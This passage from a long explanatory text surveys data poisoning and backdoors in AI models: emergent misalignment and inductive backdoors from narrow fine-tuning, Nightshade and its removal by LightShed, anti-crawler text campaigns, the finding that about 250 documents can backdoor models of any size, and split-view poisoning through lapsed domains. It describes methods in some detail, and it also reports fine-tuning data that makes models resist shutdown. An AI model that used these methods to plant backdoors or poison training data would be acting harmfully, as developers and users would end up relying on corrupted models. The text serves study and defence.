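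A December 2025 follow-up by Betley and others, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, used data that is harder to object to. In one experiment, as described by Dubiński and colleagues, the training set contained 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favourite composer, among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when asked to use that format, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time with the format, and 11% of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

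In the "inductive" backdoors of the title, the model learns the trigger and the behaviour by generalising rather than by memorising examples that contain both. The fish recipes come close to this, since the data contained only recipes but a question about a fishing trip also set off the backdoor. Searching the training data for a suspicious string would not find such a trigger.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

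The leading explanation is that a language model learns during pre-training to continue text by all sorts of people, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code can make the model write more like a malicious person, because that is one way to raise the probability of such code. The model would then also write more like that person when answering questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. They compared these features before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona",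 responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding this direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them, which shows that the feature is a cause of the misalignment.

The same team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the training drew on something the model already contained.

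Later work on other models supports the same conclusion. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open-weight models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched for web documents linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's activity before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

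Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, several related to sarcasm, and led to different kinds of bad behaviour, so a single villain feature is too simple an explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning both selects a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

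The change appears to go beyond role-playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used a probe of a model's internal activity to score whether the model treats a statement as false (0) or true (1). In Llama 3.3 70B, training the model to play a historical figure raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the score of false claims in the "historical evil" category, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28. The difference is large, although Sturgeon, Africa and Black acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief.

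The other explanation is that a broad change may be easier to learn in training than a narrow one. Being hostile in general is one simple rule, whereas "sabotage code but stay kind about everything else" needs an exception. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo and others, which found that the broad and narrow versions correspond to separate directions in the model and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. This would also explain the results with diluted datasets, where a model that was hostile everywhere would do badly on the harmless examples, so training would favor learning the exception.

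The two explanations are compatible, since a ready-made persona could be what makes the broad change easy. The second explanation fits less well with Betley and colleagues' experiments on Qwen, in which the model had begun to learn insecure code before its general answers grew measurably worse. "Easier" may therefore have to mean a smaller change to the weights rather than a faster one.

### Where the effect fails to appear

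In the original experiment, only one in five of GPT-4o's answers was misaligned. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in the smaller GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, which were from the DeepSeek and Qwen families and had more than 200 billion weights each.

Size can't be the only factor, though. Using a different training recipe, Sturgeon and colleagues got the lowest misalignment rate in the largest of three models. It was 6% in Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, compared with 10% in a Qwen model with 8 billion and 12.6% in one with 14 billion. The data matters too. Wang and colleagues found that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than insecure code, a difference they attribute to how they generated the data. In mixtures of 6,000 examples,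 misalignment appeared on their tests when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was bad, but 75% of the code (4,500 examples) had to be insecure. Both shares are far above the 1% typical of attacks on images.

Most of these datasets are also at least partly machine-written. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and casts doubt on whether it leaves a stable signature inside the model. The effect has been replicated and seems real, but its size in any given model is hard to predict.

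### Remedies, and what they leave behind

Retraining on good examples reverses the misalignment quickly, at least on the standard tests. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that insecure code had misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, using fewer than 200 examples, its misalignment rate was 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a rate of 0.5%. Some of this speed may be an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, recovery at first seemed almost immediate, mainly because the answers differed in length. With the lengths evened out, further training could move the models back and forth between the aligned and misaligned states.

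After Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless chat examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt resembled code.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't show it when the instruction is absent. Anthropic reported that this cut misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. In Dubiński and colleagues' version of the Hitler experiment, the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the instruction again. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. In other tests,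 training a model on its own answers, or including its written reasoning, reduced this kind of returning behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training early, since its models learned their task before they became misaligned. In most cases this prevented the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. But when the data is poisoned, the task is itself the sabotage, so a developer who stops early might be left with a model that writes insecure code but doesn't give the hostile answers that would have revealed the sabotage. Retraining on unrelated data carries a similar risk. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

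### An attacker who wants one bad habit

Suppose an attacker wants a coding assistant that inserts flaws into programs but otherwise behaves normally. The experiments suggest that the assistant may also recommend hiring hitmen, which a basic safety test would catch. This is an inference, since the experiments measured deliberately trained models and not a developer's response to a real attack.

The inference is strongest when poison makes up most of the fine-tuning data. With a smaller share, the model can pass the standard tests but still give hostile answers in coding contexts, where users rarely ask the personal questions that might expose them. The poison may still leave traces, since Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before their tests showed any misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low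 overall rate of misalignment can hide large shifts in particular behaviours, so a low rate is weak reassurance.

Spillover can also be the goal of an attack. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for ordinary-looking fine-tuning data that produces a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They collected 6,575 such datasets across eight behaviours. They optimised the datasets on a small model with 1.7 billion weights, but many also worked on models of other families and sizes. Such data is poorly targeted in one sense, because it could affect anyone who trains a model on it. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers who read the data predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time and a frontier language model 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

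## Nightshade and the campaigns to poison image and text generators

Most attackers want to target one particular model. But artists who object to AI companies copying their pictures usually don't know which companies are doing it, so they want poison that works on every model trained on those pictures. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, makes this kind of poison by altering a picture so that it looks normal to people but teaches an image generator to associate a word with the wrong thing.

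Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* traces the idea for Nightshade to a discussion at which Ben Zhao, who runs the lab that developed it, offered to help artists. The artist Karla Ortiz said she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

Zhao's lab also makes Glaze, a narrower tool that protects an artist against someone who fine-tunes a private copy of a generator on 10 to 20 of her pictures to imitate her style. Glaze assumes that most of those pictures carry its alteration. Nightshade instead attacks the shared base model, whose training data may include billions of other people's pictures.

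### Why a hundred pictures can be enough

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nightshade* that poison aimed at the word "dog" competes mainly with clean pictures of dogs and closely related things, which are far fewer than the pictures in the whole dataset. They therefore consider poison's share of the whole dataset the wrong measure. In a training set of 500 million pictures, a 1% share would be five million altered ones, which no artist could supply.

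Shan and colleagues checked this on LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures. They used nouns as concepts, and over 92% of these each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1%. Even counting related words, over 92% of the concepts each had less than 0.2% of the data. They call this "concept sparsity", and it helps the attacker for the same reason that small groups were easy targets in the attacks on classifiers.

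The crudest attack is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. Shan and colleagues tried this on a small generator that they trained from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean ones related to each target concept. With 500 mislabeled pictures in the training data, the generator drew the wrong thing 77% of the time, and with 1,000, 92% of the time. But anyone who looks at a cat captioned "dog" will notice the mismatch, and software that compares pictures with captions will detect it.

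Nightshade therefore uses clean-label poison, by a method close to the feature collision attack on classifiers. It takes a real photo of a dog with a correct caption and changes it slightly, so that its features resemble those of a cat:

minimise over δ: distance(F(x + δ), F(a)), while the visible size of δ stays below a limit

Here x is the dog photo, δ is the alteration, a is a picture of a cat, and F is the part of an image generator that turns pictures into features. Training pairs the caption "dog" with features that resemble those of a cat, so the generator learns to connect the two.

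The cat pictures come from an image generator too, which makes the poison stronger. Real photos of dogs differ in pose, lighting and background, so the changes they cause in the model's weights partly cancel out. Generated cats are much more alike, so poison based on them keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. Shan and colleagues needed about 100 pictures with Nightshade. They needed about 800 when they used Glaze's alterations for the same purpose, hardly fewer than with false captions.

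### How well it worked, and on which models

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the small generator and on three existing ones, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which they updated with 100,000 new pictures. They prompted each poisoned model for the target concept and counted the attack as successful if a classifier labeled the output as something else, which also happened up to 8% of the time with clean models. The success rate was 70 to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures and above 84% with 200. Many of the images labeled as the requested concept were also flawed, such as a dog with six legs. With 50 poisoned pictures, human raters considered only 20% of these images usable.

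The figure of 100 pictures may not hold for larger training sets. In an update of 100,000 pictures, it is 0.1% of the new data. For the generator trained from scratch, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the clean data and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, where "dog" has roughly 600,000 pictures, an attack on "dog" would take about 12,000 altered ones. Nobody has tested this rough extrapolation, because training a full-size generator from scratch is so expensive. An artist who hopes to affect a company's next large model would probably need help from many other artists.

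The poison's effect persists through later training on clean images. A model poisoned with 500 images still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time after an update with 200,000 clean ones.

The poison also transfers well between models. When Shan and colleagues designed it on one generator and trained a different one on it, 200 poisoned pictures gave success rates of 72% to 90%. Gradient matching, by comparison, had a success rate of 8% when transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG11. Poison designed on Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, at 85% to 90%, possibly because a better generator has learned features that other models share. An artist therefore doesn't need to know who will take her pictures or what they will train, but she also can't exempt anyone who trains on them.

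### Spread to related words

Nightshade's effect on a single model extends beyond the target word. Shan and colleagues measured this spread using the model's own text features, in which words with similar meanings lie close together. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing when prompted with concepts at various distances from the poisoned one.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
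|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The results in the last row are no worse than a clean model's. So an attack on one concept badly damages about 18 neighbours, does some damage to another 52, and does not affect the other 1,900 or so. For an attacker who wanted to poison only "dog", the effect on "puppy" and "husky" would be collateral damage, but Shan and colleagues count it as an advantage, because otherwise a developer could get around the poison by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in users' prompts. They could also increase the spread by choosing captions about related things.

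Poisoning a concept can also affect prompts worded quite differently. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although the prompt never mentioned fantasy. In a larger test with 195 artists and 28 styles, Shan and colleagues poisoned a style and then asked for paintings by artists known for it. With 200 poisoned pictures, between 91% and 96% of the results were wrong, depending on the generator. A living artist might be glad to see her name stop working as a prompt, but the poisoning also affects other artists in her style who never agreed to it.

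### Poisoning many concepts at once

Attacks on different concepts can coexist in one model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned a model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionist images, a prompt with both terms produced a cat in an impressionist style.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned more concepts, with 100 pictures for each, the whole model deteriorated. On a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, a clean Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.33 and a model that outputs random noise scored 0.20. The score fell to 0.27 with 100 poisoned concepts, 0.24 with 250, and 0.21 with 500. Image quality, measured separately, fell in the same way. With 500 concepts poisoned, even prompts nobody had targeted, such as "a person" or "a painting", produced something close to noise. They suspect that the mismatch between captions and features damages the layers that connect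 text to images, but leave the cause to later work.

At this point the attack is indiscriminate, and it no longer needs only a small number of poisoned pictures. Attacking 250 concepts takes 25,000 of them, which make up a fifth of the data when added to 100,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues cite the same share for earlier indiscriminate attacks on classifiers. The generator trained from scratch on a million clean pictures didn't break down until about 500 concepts were attacked, which took 50,000 poisoned pictures, or about 5% of the data. These results show that a model can be wrecked this way, but not that a few hundred artists could do it to a company that trains on billions of pictures.

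### Raising the price of scraping

In a statement quoted by DailyAI, the Nightshade team says it wants to make training on work that companies have not licensed more expensive, so that licences look cheap by comparison. The team does not describe destruction as its purpose. Artists can already add their work to opt-out lists or use a robots.txt file, which asks crawlers to stay away from a site, but developers can ignore these requests, and artists have no reliable way to find out if they do.

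Shawn Shan, the Nightshade paper's first author, told The Markup (*Meet Nightshade*, 2023) that he hoped to give companies and artists a reason to work together. He also confirmed that Nightshade cannot affect pictures that companies have already collected. The paper suggests that large rights holders could coordinate. For example, Disney might poison "Cinderella" by itself and agree with other studios to poison "mermaid".

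Artists took up Nightshade quickly. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads in the first five days, and the LightShed project, which works on removing such poison, puts combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at over 8.8 million. These numbers indicate interest in the tools but don't measure how many altered pictures ended up in training data.

Some critics have likened Nightshade to a cyberattack. A more specific complaint is that it can harm people the artist didn't mean to target. In principle, developers should be safe if they pay for clean originals or stay away from the artist's site, but the alteration stays in the file when somebody copies or reposts it, as Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* (August 2026) points out. An academic who downloads a public dataset may get the picture from a repost and never see the artist's objection.

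Small developers are probably more exposed than large ones. Shan and colleagues found that a model trained on less clean data takes less poison to corrupt, and that an existing generator can be poisoned by updating it with a modest number of new pictures. They list several smaller companies that train this way. Once a model has been poisoned to produce cats when asked for dogs, it does so for every user, including people who had no part in collecting the data.

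One reply is that some harm is acceptable because AI companies did wrong first. *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*, a French article from April 2026, presents the view that poisoning can be an ethical form of civil disobedience when AI companies violate people's rights with the state's approval. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate these systems but finds it hard to call this resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

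Shan and colleagues reply, more practically, that a developer who can detect the poison is free to leave it out. Nightshade would then work as a "do not train" sign that a crawler can't ignore without damaging the model trained on its data. I think this is the best argument for the tool, but it helps only developers who have a good detector.

### LightShed and the removal of the poison

Good detectors did not exist when Nightshade came out. Shan and colleagues tried several filters, including one that checks whether a picture matches its caption. That filter caught 47% of the poisoned pictures but wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, and removing what it caught lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. Mikhail Kazdagli of the security firm Symmetry Systems predicted "continual defenses and counter-defenses" in the AI Business article *The Insidious Way Artists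 Can Thwart AI Training on Their Art*, and said the real question was how much it would cost companies to get past each new defence.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, took advantage of the fact that anyone can download Nightshade. They ran such tools on pictures of their own and trained a network to recognise what the tools had added. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the network does this. It suppresses the content of a picture, amplifies any regular pattern laid over it, and reconstructs the alteration. Subtracting the reconstruction from the picture gives a cleaned version:

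cleaned picture = altered picture − estimated alteration

LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones. Foerster and colleagues report that it also removes the poison effectively, and that a single trained network can recognise pictures altered by several different tools.

Removing the poison undermines Nightshade's purpose more than detecting it does. A developer that could only detect the poison would have to leave the picture out, as the artist wanted, whereas one that can remove it can train on the picture. Cleaning billions of pictures still raises developers' costs, which was Nightshade's aim, but nobody has shown that this cost comes close to the price of licences.

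LightShed is trained on examples, so a new tool that leaves a different kind of pattern might get past it until somebody retrains it. A perfect score on clean test pictures also can't rule out a small error rate, which would matter in a dataset of billions. The team shares its code only on request and for research, although a large company could presumably build its own version. The University of Cambridge, where some of the researchers work, says they published the method to let artists know that the existing tools have serious problems. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, another member of the team, calls it a chance to "co-evolve defenses".

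Zhao's lab does not appear to have released a new defence in response to LightShed. In early November 2026, the news on the University of Chicago's *Glaze* page listed version 2.1, with changes "to resist a new attack", but that version predates LightShed. The only later release listed, version 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards.

Glaze had already been through several such rounds. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested version 2.0 on one cartoonist's work and found it no better than its predecessor against a copyist who first processes the pictures. The lab then released version 2.1, which it claimed was more resistant, but *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results in removing that version's alterations too.

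By 2026, removing such alterations no longer took a specialised tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise this image". This defeated protections in eight case studies and clearly outperformed LightShed against Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. More capable models did better, so the problem is likely to get worse for artists. None of the eight cases involved Nightshade, whose poison might behave differently. But Nightshade shares a disadvantage that Pleimling and colleagues identify. An artist can't improve the alteration in a picture once a crawler has copied it, while the developer can wait for a better way to remove it.

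### Corrupted text for crawlers

Similar campaigns now target language models. The most ambitious is Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026. It asks website operators to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which draws on reporting by The Register. The data is mostly buggy code. Futurism relays the claim that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies, but its only source is someone The Register does not name.

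Poison Fountain's organisers have a different goal from Nightshade's. They see AI as a threat and hope to make the models themselves worse, so a company can't escape by buying a licence. This is an attempt at indiscriminate poisoning, and the evidence behind it is weaker than the organisers suggest. They were inspired by the 2025 finding that a near-constant number of documents can poison a language model, whatever its size. But the researchers planted a backdoor, which is a much narrower change than making a model write bad code in general. Futurism also questions how widely the campaign will catch on and how much of its data will get past the companies' filters.

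Outsiders have little hope of finding out whether the poisoning works. Rambler, summarising an article from the technology site MakeUseOf, notes that most AI companies ignore the subject or rarely comment on it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but that doesn't show whether any of them work.

The campaigns' most visible successes probably don't involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members spread the story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story as fact, though the company has since corrected it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who put up a web page about his imaginary talent for eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Developers don't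 retrain their models that fast, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, and the same explanation fits the rabies story. These tricks show that AI search relies on bad sources, but they don't change a model's weights.

ShieldFont is a free web font released in summer 2026. According to TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish*, about a quarter of the words in the page's code are wrong, and the font displays the right ones to human readers. The font's makers ran altered passages through FineWeb-Edu, a quality filter used to build a large public training dataset. Only about one in ten of the passages that had passed before the change still passed. In the makers' tests, 55.8% of altered passages no longer made the original factual claim. If the same share applies to those that pass the filter, then for every 100 good passages a site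 would otherwise have contributed, about six misleading ones get in and 90 drop out. ShieldFont would then mostly keep text out of datasets and only slightly poison them.

This seems to suit its makers. In Qazinform's *A new font was created to protect online writing from AI*, they say they are not against AI, only against the idea that "publishing is the same as consenting". They concede that a determined scraper could reverse the substitutions on any one site, and aim instead to make scraping in bulk more expensive. The font already causes problems for bystanders, because the screen readers that blind people use also rely on the page's code. Its makers have had to add special handling for screen readers, and the font may also hurt a site's search ranking.

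Website owners can also waste a crawler's time without trying to corrupt a model. Programs such as Nepenthes lead suspicious crawlers into an endless maze of links and meaningless pages, and Cloudflare sells a service with a similar feature, AI Labyrinth. A maze is more targeted than an altered picture because it affects only visitors that behave like scrapers. It also protects everything on the site, but only while the material stays there.

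The dispute over bystanders has spread from image generators to text generators. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* (August 2026) argues that the worst damage may occur in systems used by hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often rely on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks than the big chatbots. It gives no example, and a hospital's supplier may never crawl the poisoned sites. Still, the argument fits the evidence from image generators, where small datasets took the least poison to corrupt and the best defences required skill and money. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the large companies are prepared to accept some poison from Reddit because they want the rest of what people write there.

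## 250 poisoned documents in public training data

How much poisoned text a company can tolerate in its training data depends on whether clean text dilutes the poison. Researchers used to assume that it does. Studies of poisoned pre-training gave the attacker a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, so doubling the training text meant doubling the poison. If this assumption were right, the largest models would be the hardest to attack, because nobody could plant enough poisoned text.

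In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted 250 poisoned documents in the training text of models of very different sizes, and every model learned the backdoor. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* calls this the largest study of data poisoning to date.

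### The same poison in twenty times as much text

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, they also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

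Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of each model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training.

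The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the poison had to make up the same share of the training data as it did for the smallest model.

| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
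| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell nearly 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, from one token in 29,000 to one in 620,000, and the attack still worked. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 poisoned documents.

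The number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes is better described as near-constant than constant. A chart published by Anthropic shows that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the others, even though the poison was least diluted in the smallest model. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart, so 250 is probably close to the minimum for this attack.

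The team found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They varied the poison's share between 0.1% and 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Fine-tuning gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, shifted the number needed from 20 to 90. Another behaviour or training recipe could therefore require more or fewer than 250 poisoned documents.

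### Why clean text may not dilute a rare trigger

The word-scoring spam filter offers a simple explanation. Its score for "Northgate" depends only on messages that contain the name, so a million more messages without it would leave the score at 0.09. If the attacker chooses a word that nobody else uses, every message containing it is poison, so the attacker alone determines its score.

Something similar probably happens in a language model. Training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to change what the model writes after the trigger. It still dilutes the backdoor somewhat, because the same weights process all text, and the German backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the additional clean text in their training data.

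How the poisoned examples are grouped during training also matters a little. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the model's weights after each batch. When the team put more poisoned examples in a batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch have less effect than the same 50 spread over many batches.

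None of this helps an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured that kind of damage by comparing the perplexity that a poisoned model and a clean one assign to the same clean text:

damage = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison's share of the training text, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Adding clean text lowers the poison's share and therefore the damage. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls. If a is 2, cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth.

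Simple theory also predicts an exponent of two. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss. If the loss is smooth there, it rises with the square of the distance the weights move. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, so the loss should rise in proportion to ε². But in actual training runs, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the stage of training.

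Halder and colleagues think the reason is that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in language. Limiting the influence of such examples also limits the influence of poison, but it loses some of that information. They worked out the best compromise in a simplified model, where a number q describes how rare extreme examples are. The exponent relating damage to the poison's share is q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the number of things to learn, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 3, these are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison's share to a hundredth would reduce the damage to about a sixteenth in the first case and less than a four-hundredth in the second. The link between this model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

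Supporters of Poison Fountain would therefore have to supply more poison as companies train on more text.

Poison about a well-known subject may fall in between, because clean text also discusses that subject. Victoria Graf and colleagues tested such poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026). They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company in a pair of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. The poison had no trigger. Within each comparison, it made up the same share of the training data at every model size, so the largest model, which trained on more text, saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before instruction tuning, the bias was roughly the same at every size. If only the count mattered, the larger models should have become more biased, unless the bias had already reached its ceiling.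 This is weak evidence that share matters for this kind of poison, but the experiment did not vary count and share separately.

### How far the result extends

Producing gibberish after a nonsense phrase is easy to teach a model and fairly harmless. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them. Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safeguards, and says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for these backdoors. The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying because they did include a backdoor for harmful requests, and its success again hardly depended on the amount of clean data.

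The result also covers only models with up to 13 billion weights. A model with 520 billion weights may need about 42 times as much training text as the largest model in the study, according to the estimate that NIST cites. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004% of that text, but nobody has published a test at that size. It is also uncertain whether backdoors from pre-training survive later stages of training, and most of the effect disappeared in the study's own small experiments.

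Research in 2026 has moved on to more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) examines whether poisoned web content can make an AI agent take a harmful action, not just write bad text, after all stages of training. It also cites work in which the trigger never appears explicitly in the training data.

### Pictures that change after someone lists them

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because the training data includes more of the web while the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has been getting any particular document into the training data, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

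*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already described two ways to overcome that difficulty. One exploits the fact that many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and publishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, has to download them from the original websites, and the content at those addresses may have changed since the list was compiled.

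Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the dataset's maker and a later user see different content at the same address. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what appears at its addresses, so the attacker doesn't need to break into anything. At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of the pictures in any of the ten datasets in the study. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in four of the datasets.

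| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | Share on lapsed domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 | Minimum downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% (about 750,000 pictures) | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% (about 200,000) | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% (about 2,600) | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% (about 600) | 7 |

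Older lists tend to contain more lapsed domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have gained control of 0.1% of it by buying $1,000 worth of lapsed domains, because its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it.

To count the downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of a real attack in CC-3M and LAION-400M and found none.

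An attacker who buys a domain controls only the pictures, because the captions are fixed in the list, but that is enough to poison a model. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. They chose captions that already contained the wrong label they wanted and paired them with the target picture. The model then gave the wrong label to six of ten target pictures. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag ten harmless pictures as obscene and succeeded with nine. Both results come from a single training run, so the rates are rough.

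### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

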